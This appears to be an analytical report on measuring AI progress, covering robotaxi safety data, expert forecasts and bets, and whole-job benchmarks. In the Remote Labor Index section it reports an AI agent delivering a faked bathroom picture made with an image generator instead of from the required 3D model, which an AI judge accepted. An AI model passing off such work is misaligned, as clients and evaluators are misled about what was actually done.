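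Waymo enters a new area in stages. Before a planned launch in Germany, specialist drivers would map the streets and run tests in its cars, AFP reported in *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The company later removes the human supervisors, then admits the public. On 8 July 2026, Holt reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that Waymo was about to take supervisors out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Three of those cities were open to the public eight weeks later, but the whole process takes longer because mapping and supervised driving come first.

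Atlanta is the newest city where Waymo has driven enough miles to publish a comparison with human drivers. Over 8.6 million miles there, its cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.44 for human drivers in the same parts of the city. The cars' rate in Phoenix, where they have driven ten times as far, was 0.56. So the cars' skill transfers from one American city to another, given preparation. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts complain the data come only from city roads Waymo has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold in places Waymo has yet to enter.

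Wayve's approach is closer to that of a visitor driving a hired car in Lisbon. The company said that after about 500 hours of American driving, a model trained in Britain drove as well in America as it had in Britain, even though it had to switch to the other side of the road. Most people drive less than that in a year, and they usually adjust to the other side of the road in days. In 2025 Wayve took its system on a tour of some 90 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, many of them absent from its training data, with a person at the wheel ready to take over. The tour is good evidence that one model can cope with many kinds of street, but there is no published count of how often the person took over, so nobody can compare the system with a human visitor.

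Tesla also wants cars that can drive without a detailed map of each city. It began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and started offering some rides without one in January 2026. Its driver-assistance software works over a far larger area than Waymo's taxis cover, but it is a Level 2 system, so the owner is responsible for the driving. Because the software's crash rate reflects the person and the software together, it can't show how the software would do alone.

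Dense mixed traffic, such as India's, would be a harder test. Cars there share the road with motorcycles, handcarts, pedestrians and sometimes cows, and drivers often ignore the painted lanes. A driver joins a busy road by edging forward until somebody gives way, so a car that waits for a safe gap may never move. Swaayatt Robots, an Indian start-up, has filmed its cars in traffic like this, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of driverless and human crash rates on such roads.

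### The long tail

The long tail consists of situations that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress on the road or a horse in a tunnel, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. It will then meet one every 10,000 miles, which for a typical American driver is about every nine months.

Over a lifetime of 700,000 miles, that driver would have about 70 such encounters, nearly all of them the first of their kind. People can't learn to handle these situations by practice, so they rely on general knowledge: they know what a mattress is and can guess that it won't suddenly change lanes. Waymo's fleet would have met each kind about 27 times by June 2026, often enough for engineers to prepare the cars for it. But if other events occur only once in a billion miles, the fleet probably hasn't met most of them yet, and its cars will have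 to rely on general knowledge, as people do.

Crash statistics also miss many failures in which nobody gets hurt. For example, the safety comparison records no problem with a trip in which an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a block of flats in Dallas. A deputy constable had to get in and drive it away. DeLatte describes the police video in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (2026).

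### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other traffic generally has to stop, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company corrected the software and said the fix had reached the whole fleet by 17 November 2025. In December it issued a formal recall, which for a robotaxi usually just means a software update.

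The fix evidently didn't end the problem. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If the fix had worked well, few of the incidents should have come after it, but their timing doesn't prove the fix was useless. The fleet did more than half of its driving after the fix, so it would have had more than half of the incidents then even if nothing had changed.

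School buses are common, so this failure is more worrying than one involving a horse in a tunnel. The difficulty may be that a single rule can require engineers to handle dozens of different situations. The bus's stop arm may swing out when the car is already alongside, a lorry may hide the lights, or the bus may be on the far side of a wide road, where the law differs.

Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, but NHTSA (2026) opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

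Human drivers also break the school bus law, and surveys of bus drivers suggest that they do so tens of millions of times a year in the United States. A fair comparison with self-driving cars would use the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. The danger to children is the same whether a person or a machine passes the bus, but the cause may differ. Many people who do it know the rule and are in a hurry, whereas a machine may do it because it lacks understanding.

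### Closed lanes and dark traffic lights

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways because its cars had driven few miles on them. After the company added freeways to its operating domain, several robotaxis failed in a new way by driving past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 as a result, as Miller reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

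In November, after that recall, California barred Waymo from its freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's reasons were that three cars had, on separate occasions, driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately holding back traffic. Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs the traffic. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

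In each of these cases, something temporary overrode the road's usual layout or signals. Cones closed a lane that was normally open, and an officer's hand signal took priority over a green light. A person who has never seen a police car weaving across a freeway will probably guess that the police want everyone to slow down. A system that relies on a map and past examples needs to recognise that, for the moment, neither applies.

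These failures also spread differently from human ones. If a motorist misreads some cones, other drivers won't necessarily make the same mistake, but every Waymo runs much the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in thousands. A successful correction is also likely to reach thousands of cars, whereas human drivers can't all be taught about cones overnight.

Waymo's remote help can be delayed when many cars need it at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. When traffic lights across the city went dark, some Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked them, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker, and the power cut produced so many of these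 requests that cars had to wait for an answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every two hours. That is about 500 minutes of work an hour, enough for eight or nine people. If a power cut makes every car ask for help once every ten minutes, the work rises to 6,000 minutes an hour and takes 100 people. Planners who staff for an ordinary day assume that the cars run into difficulty independently, but a power cut, flood or earthquake gives them all the same difficulty at once, when the city most needs clear roads.

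### How many miles would prove it?

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatality to show that they are at least as safe as people. The reasoning is the same as for a robot with a perfect record, with miles in place of trials. If F is the tiny chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of n miles without one is very close to e^(−Fn), so 95 per cent confidence requires

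e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 0.0000000109) to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. In 2016 that looked impractical, because a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years. Showing a 20 per cent improvement over people, if the cars really were that much better, would take 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

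Waymo has driven far enough for the first of these tests. It had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June and reports driving over 4 million miles a week, so its total in early December 2026 is probably about 360 million.

But the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Shaban reports that nobody blamed the Waymo. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and a third vehicle then hit the rider and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025). In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

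None of these accounts suggests bad driving by the Waymo. It would be unfair to leave them out for that reason, however, because the human baseline also includes blameless drivers. With k fatal crashes, the required distance is μ / F, where μ is the number for which

e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/k!) = 0.05.

Driverless Future, a website about driverless cars, objects that RAND's figure for human drivers counts deaths, although one crash can kill several people. This makes the human rate too high, but a larger problem makes it too low. The Waymo count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the human count should include every driver in a fatal crash, and many crashes involve two or more. On that basis, Teoh and colleagues' data give 4,895 fatal involvements over 222 billion miles of human driving on the ordinary roads of Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

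| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At the second rate, which is the fairer one, three fatal crashes in about 360 million miles would be just enough to show that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. With one more fatal crash, the evidence would no longer be enough. Some of the recent miles were also on freeways or in cities that the baseline doesn't cover. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a conclusion about deaths. At its present pace, it should have enough within a year or so, unless there are many more fatal crashes.

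For now, serious injuries are the better guide because they are common enough to show a clear difference. No number of miles driven in some cities can establish how the cars would do elsewhere. For example, 300 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco are weak evidence of how they would do in their first thousand miles in Mumbai.

### A fair test in a foreign city

Few people have measured how well human drivers adapt to an unfamiliar city in a way that allows comparison with machines. Hire-car insurers could provide a rough baseline from their existing records by comparing claims per mile for visitors and local customers driving the same car models.

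An experiment would give better evidence. The organisers could recruit a hundred ordinary drivers who had never been to the country, and enter a self-driving system whose developers had collected no data there. They would announce the city only on the day, so that the developers could not prepare for it. The drivers and the system would get the same summary of the local traffic rules and the same ordinary navigation map, without a survey of every lane. The drivers could phone a friend and the system could call its remote staff, but the organisers would record each call.

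Crashes would be too rare to use as the score. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, a hundred visitors who each drove 500 miles would have 0.2 crashes in total. Instead, a driving instructor with a second set of pedals could sit in every car, and the organisers could count how often the instructor had to step in. One intervention per 100 miles would give 500 in total, which is plenty for a comparison. The instructor would know whether a person or a machine was driving, so other judges should review the incidents using reconstructions that hide this. The judges should also count broken traffic rules, and record how long each trip took because a car could avoid every intervention by hardly moving.

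The most informative result would be how each driver's score changes over time. The organisers would score every driver at home, then in the first, tenth and fiftieth hours abroad. A system might drive better than people at home but lose more of its skill on arrival, or recover it more slowly. The developers could also enter a second car that had the usual months of mapping and supervised driving in the city. The gap between the two cars would show how much of a robotaxi's skill comes from knowing the city.

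## Forecasts and bets that name these tasks

A claim about AI can be checked once someone names a task, a standard and a date. Since 2016, AI researchers have predicted when AI would handle phone banking, fold laundry and outrun people, and a prominent critic of the field has bet on whether AI will understand a novel. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to see how the forecasters did.

### Laundry by 2022, new theorems by 2059

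For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in mid-2016 about when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Between 24 and 52 of them gave estimates for each task. None of the tasks was summarising, and driving came up only in a separate question about the job of truck driver.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. That year can hide deep disagreement. If half the respondents were certain of success within ten years and the other half saw no chance of it for a century, the average would reach 50 per cent by year ten.

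| Task and standard | 50% date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Start of 2022 | Date missed, speed still unproven |
| Provide phone banking "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans" | Mid-2024 | No published evidence of success |
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people, unaided | 2027 | Not yet due |
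| Beat "the fastest human runners" over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | Early 2028 | Almost certainly met |
| Routinely prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals" | 2059 | Largely met |

The race is the clearest success. Lightning, the robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026, averaged a pace that would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance. One could object that Lightning has not raced the best human runners over 5 km. Its closed course was also easier than a street full of pedestrians, but human road races are run on closed streets too.

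Laundry is harder to judge because the standard includes speed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later review of the survey, still listed laundry as a task AI could not do after the 2022 date had passed. Robots now fold laundry commercially with occasional remote help, but nobody appears to have timed one against a shop assistant.

The phone banking task includes one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card, and requires the machine to be no more annoying than a person. AI agents still fail many tasks at a simulated bank, and customers on Taobao rated AI-led chats lower than human ones. Only a randomised trial at a bank, counting complaints as well as results, would settle whether AI can do this task.

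Waymo's record shows that a machine can drive more safely than people on prepared city streets, but not that one can drive a truck. It is also debatable whether Waymo's cars drive "unaided", since they have remote helpers.

The forecast for mathematics was off by decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results may not fully match the survey's task, which included coming up with the theorems as well as proving them.

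AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, which cover 39 tasks with about 250 estimates each. Respondents were told that a task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Under this definition, a demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the absence of one may only mean that nobody has tried.

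In 2023 researchers expected 33 of the 39 tasks, including laundry, phone banking and the race, to be feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included wiring a new house (17 years), proving publishable theorems (22 years) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years, or about 2050). According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers answered another survey in December 2024, and their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one already, less than two years after that survey.

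### How the wording moves the date

The surveys also asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three surveys it was much later.

| Survey | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations |
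|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. The word "tasks" may also suggest work done at a computer, while "occupations" suggests physical work too. Or respondents may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although they had been asked to consider only what was possible.

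The forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that machines would do so within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance in 34 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, and nobody knows which gives better forecasts, so the researchers weighted them equally. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting curves to the answers and combining those curves both require judgement.

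Researchers can also become more optimistic about particular tasks without expecting human-level AI any sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that included some of the people surveyed in 2016. Their forecast date for machines that could do everything moved from 2062 to 2076, which may be due to chance, while the dates for several nearer milestones moved earlier.

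Because of these effects, a headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" is not very informative unless it includes the question the experts were asked. The dates for single tasks are probably more useful, since respondents are less likely to have different things in mind, but they come from the same two forms of question.

### Gary Marcus's list and the bet with Miles Brundage

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a person who can't program, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk to bet on his more optimistic view.

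In December 2024, Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

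They left out the kitchen and other physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and partly because hardware progress is hard to predict. The table shows the state of the ten tasks in December 2026. The judges have not ruled on any of them.

| Task | State | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Unproven | Nobody appears to have published a full test |
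| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Unproven | The latest models lack published scores |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions | Unproven | Factual accuracy as well as style |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Disputed | How many games count as "almost any" |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases | Disputed | Whether one clean brief is enough |
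| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Disputed | How difficult the program is |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not shown | Literary judgement |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown | Literary judgement |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Disputed | Whether mathematics counts, and how much people helped |
| Turn published proofs into checkable form | Probably within reach | A perfect score on 20 papers |

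Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must do everything else on the list, including making a Nobel-calibre discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges may have to decide whether solving a Millennium Prize problem is a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery.

Several readers of Marcus and Brundage's post found the wording too loose. One objected that a single legal brief without invented cases could be a fluke. Another pointed out that 10,000 lines of an operating system are far harder to write than 10,000 lines of a simple website. Others thought that a machine able to win major prizes for books, films and science would be well beyond human level, since hardly any people can do even one. When a reader asked how the judges would treat a film with an ambiguous ending, one of the bettors replied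 that a great answer would include the ambiguity and the considerations on each side.

The mathematics task is stricter because the bettors amended it after criticism. The judges would choose 20 papers from different fields that rely only on results already in a computer's library, or within easy reach of it, and the AI would have to convert all 20. A system that got 95 per cent of papers right would have a 36 per cent chance of passing (0.95²⁰). The other tasks have no such threshold, but under the agreement a system that nobody has built still counts as feasible if it would take about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

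Forecasters on the website Metaculus saw the creative tasks as the obstacle. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 of them gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Yet on related questions, forecasters gave a 99 per cent chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90 per cent chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. They also gave a 96 per cent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen by then.

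Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen is the clearest remaining failure on the 2022 list. Nobody has shown a robot doing it reliably, and it is the kind of task Marcus and Brundage dropped.

### Rodney Brooks scores himself

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

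By mid-2026 Brooks had settled several of his predictions early. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared himself right that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and did not see how it could expand fivefold in a year. Waymo had already reached 14 by September, but it would still have to more than triple that number in 2027 to reach 50, so Brooks will probably be right.

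Another, more debatable prediction by Brooks was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Many passengers would say that Waymo has offered this for years. Brooks disagrees because people at Waymo can send instructions to a car in difficulty, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing", his category for things that look like what he predicted but depend on hidden human help.

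He has a point about what companies promised in 2018, when "driverless" meant no human help at all. But his original wording didn't mention remote advice, and by adding that condition afterwards he turned a prediction that appeared wrong into one that is still undecided. For the 50-city prediction, he relaxed the condition and counted services like Waymo's, which made it harder for him to be right.

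Brooks predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and that none would carry parcels from a van through the front door. He has now marked both predictions as correct because he sees no convincing demonstration of either. He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not appear in a laboratory before 2026 or as an expensive product before 2030. He says there has still been no such demonstration, and that the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways.

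That last criticism is too sweeping, since Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in three real homes. But the robot had wheels and could not climb stairs, so it does not meet Brooks's description.

A "no earlier than" prediction can be wrong only if the event happens before the date given. If home robots arrive in 2060, Brooks's 2030 date will still count as correct, although it will have been 30 years too early as an estimate of their arrival. His record is good evidence that companies promised too much about cars and robots, but weaker evidence that he knew how long either would take.

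### Too slow about software

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

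Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that, by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that point in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the figure passed $100 billion by July.

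Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it might slow down again. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as a small step, although these scores tend to follow a curve on which that rise represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20 per cent.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7. On a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60 per cent and the actual score was 72.6. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 points too low. Some people anticipated a fast year, but their misses were mostly underestimates.

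Progress has also been slower than in some forecasts. Todd says that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. He and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

Todd's main examples are mathematics, programming and revenue. None is a physical task, so his findings don't conflict with Brooks's. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI on computer tasks, while companies have often overestimated machines that have to move through the physical world. Running is an exception, because robots reached the 5 km race milestone about two years earlier than the researchers predicted.

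### Theorems before housework

AI solved famous open problems in mathematics before robots could do housework reliably. The best entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge still failed more than half of its simulated chores. Most of the researchers surveyed had expected housework to come first. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry almost 38 years before they could prove publishable theorems. In 2023 they still expected a robot to wire a new house five years before AI could prove such theorems.

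Respondents made the same mistake about jobs. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, the most common type of answer was computing and mathematical work, with 91 responses. Science came next with 77, then healthcare, management and the arts. Building trades and cleaning were not in the top five. Respondents may have seen the difficulty in research but not in plumbing because they knew their own work so well. Their answers are also evidence against the idea that they gave such a late date for all occupations because they were thinking of manual work.

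Asterisk later judged the researchers' forecasts in the 2016 survey "just right" overall. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both can be true, because an average across 32 tasks can look accurate when some dates are much too early and others much too late. The researchers had the order of the tasks wrong, which can be seen only in the separate dates.

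Moravec's paradox broadly fits the order of AI's advances but gives no dates. Brooks was right to expect slow progress in homes, but his 2018 list of predictions left out mathematics, and he admits he had no idea that language models would be the next big advance. According to Todd, one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics was Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose July 2025 forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

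Some forecasters put both kinds of task in one bet without saying which they expected first. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet that at most one item on a list, with all items counting equally, would happen by the end of 2025. The list included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any, in less than 120 per cent of the time a person takes. The dishwashing task is better specified than most of those in the surveys because it sets limits on both speed and damage.

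Nobody appears to have published a dated forecast that AI would solve famous mathematical problems before it could do ordinary chores. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027.

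## Whole jobs and unfamiliar puzzles as rival tests

Folding laundry and summarising a novel are each only one of the things a person can do, and developers can prepare a system specifically for either. Some researchers prefer to test a whole paid job, including the parts that a test designer would leave out. Others give the system a problem it has never seen and measure how quickly it learns. In late 2026 these two kinds of test give very different impressions of the same models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a nearly perfect score on a set of unfamiliar games, but it can't yet do the work of a small research organisation to the standard its staff have to meet.

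### Nilsson's employment test

Adams and colleagues adopted their goal for the field from Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 that an "employment test" should replace Turing's imitation game. To pass, a program must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. In lecture slides, Nilsson listed jobs including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

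Employers already know what acceptable work looks like and lose money if they misjudge it, so researchers don't have to invent a standard. There are also too many kinds of job to write a separate program for each, so Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could be taught a job, as people are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) treats the employment test as more demanding than the coffee test or having a robot take a university degree.

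A machine can replace a worker without doing what the worker did, though. Lift operators lost their jobs to a panel of buttons, which nobody would call intelligent. People can also keep jobs that machines could do, for example because the law requires a human signature. Employment figures are therefore a poor way to score Nilsson's test, so researchers have to give machines the work and look at the results.

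The recent attempts to test AI on whole jobs cover only work at a computer. Even a perfect score on all of them would not show whether AI can do the job of a cleaner or a roofer's helper.

### Comparing finished products

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals contributed tasks based on their own work, along with the necessary files and a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation compared that product with a model's, without knowing which was which. In OpenAI's first results, the best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons.

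Scores on the public tasks have since risen considerably, but they may overstate what the models can do. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made tasks, has added tasks of its own to the benchmark and publishes scores on both the original and extended versions.

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
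| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Fable 5 comes last on the original tasks and first on Mercor's new ones. If the new tasks were only harder, the models would probably have kept roughly the same order. Some of the other models may have trained on the public tasks or close imitations of them. Mercor gains when developers distrust public tests, so this needs independent confirmation. The table also leaves out the strongest recent models. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, although the company defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

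Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose occupations by their share of the economy. They expect the most expensive models to matter mainly in a few fields, so their test of 206 tasks covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and omits government and property. This selection suits an investor who wants to know where the next model will earn money. It would be a worse measure of how close AI is to human level than a selection by economic share, because the ordinary work it omits is what most people do.

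The main weakness of GDPval as an employment test is that each request arrives complete. In an office, someone first has to find out which of three spreadsheets is current and what the client meant by "a short overview", then deal with the client's comments the next day. GDPval also compares work products in pairs, and the better of the two may not be good enough to use. A market report with clearer prose and better charts than its rival might win despite a wrong total that would cause trouble for the manager who sent it out.

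### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. They include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare what it delivers with the professional's version. They count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good.

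When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale Labs, reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. Some reports give Fable 5 16.1 per cent because, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains, American export controls had interrupted its test after 218 projects. A score of 16.1 per cent matches 35 successes in 218 projects and 15.8 per cent matches 38 in 240, so the evaluators have probably completed the test since.

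More favourable test conditions explain part of the rise. Each of the newer models had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent played a demanding client and sent the work back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own output. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

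Many of the failures look fine at first glance. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's picture was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator instead of from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

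The faked bathroom also shows why the evaluators have to be people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human one. But it passed far too many of the newer models' projects, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.3 per cent. To catch the fake, a judge must open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and current agents are bad at using such programs, whether to do the work or to mark it. The AI judge is still useful for tracking progress because it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

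Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. The models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. So the length of tasks AI can complete, a popular measure of progress in programming, is a poor guide to freelance work in general.

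If failed attempts are useless, a pass rate of 15.8 per cent means that trying the AI first saves an average of about 1.8 of the 11.5 hours a median project takes. The client saves time overall only if checking the AI's work takes less than that. In practice, a client could often reuse parts of a failed attempt, which would increase the saving.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

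Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria for an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The unmet criteria may be harder than the others, so meeting the remaining 35 per cent could take more than a third of the total effort.

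*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a trial of those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

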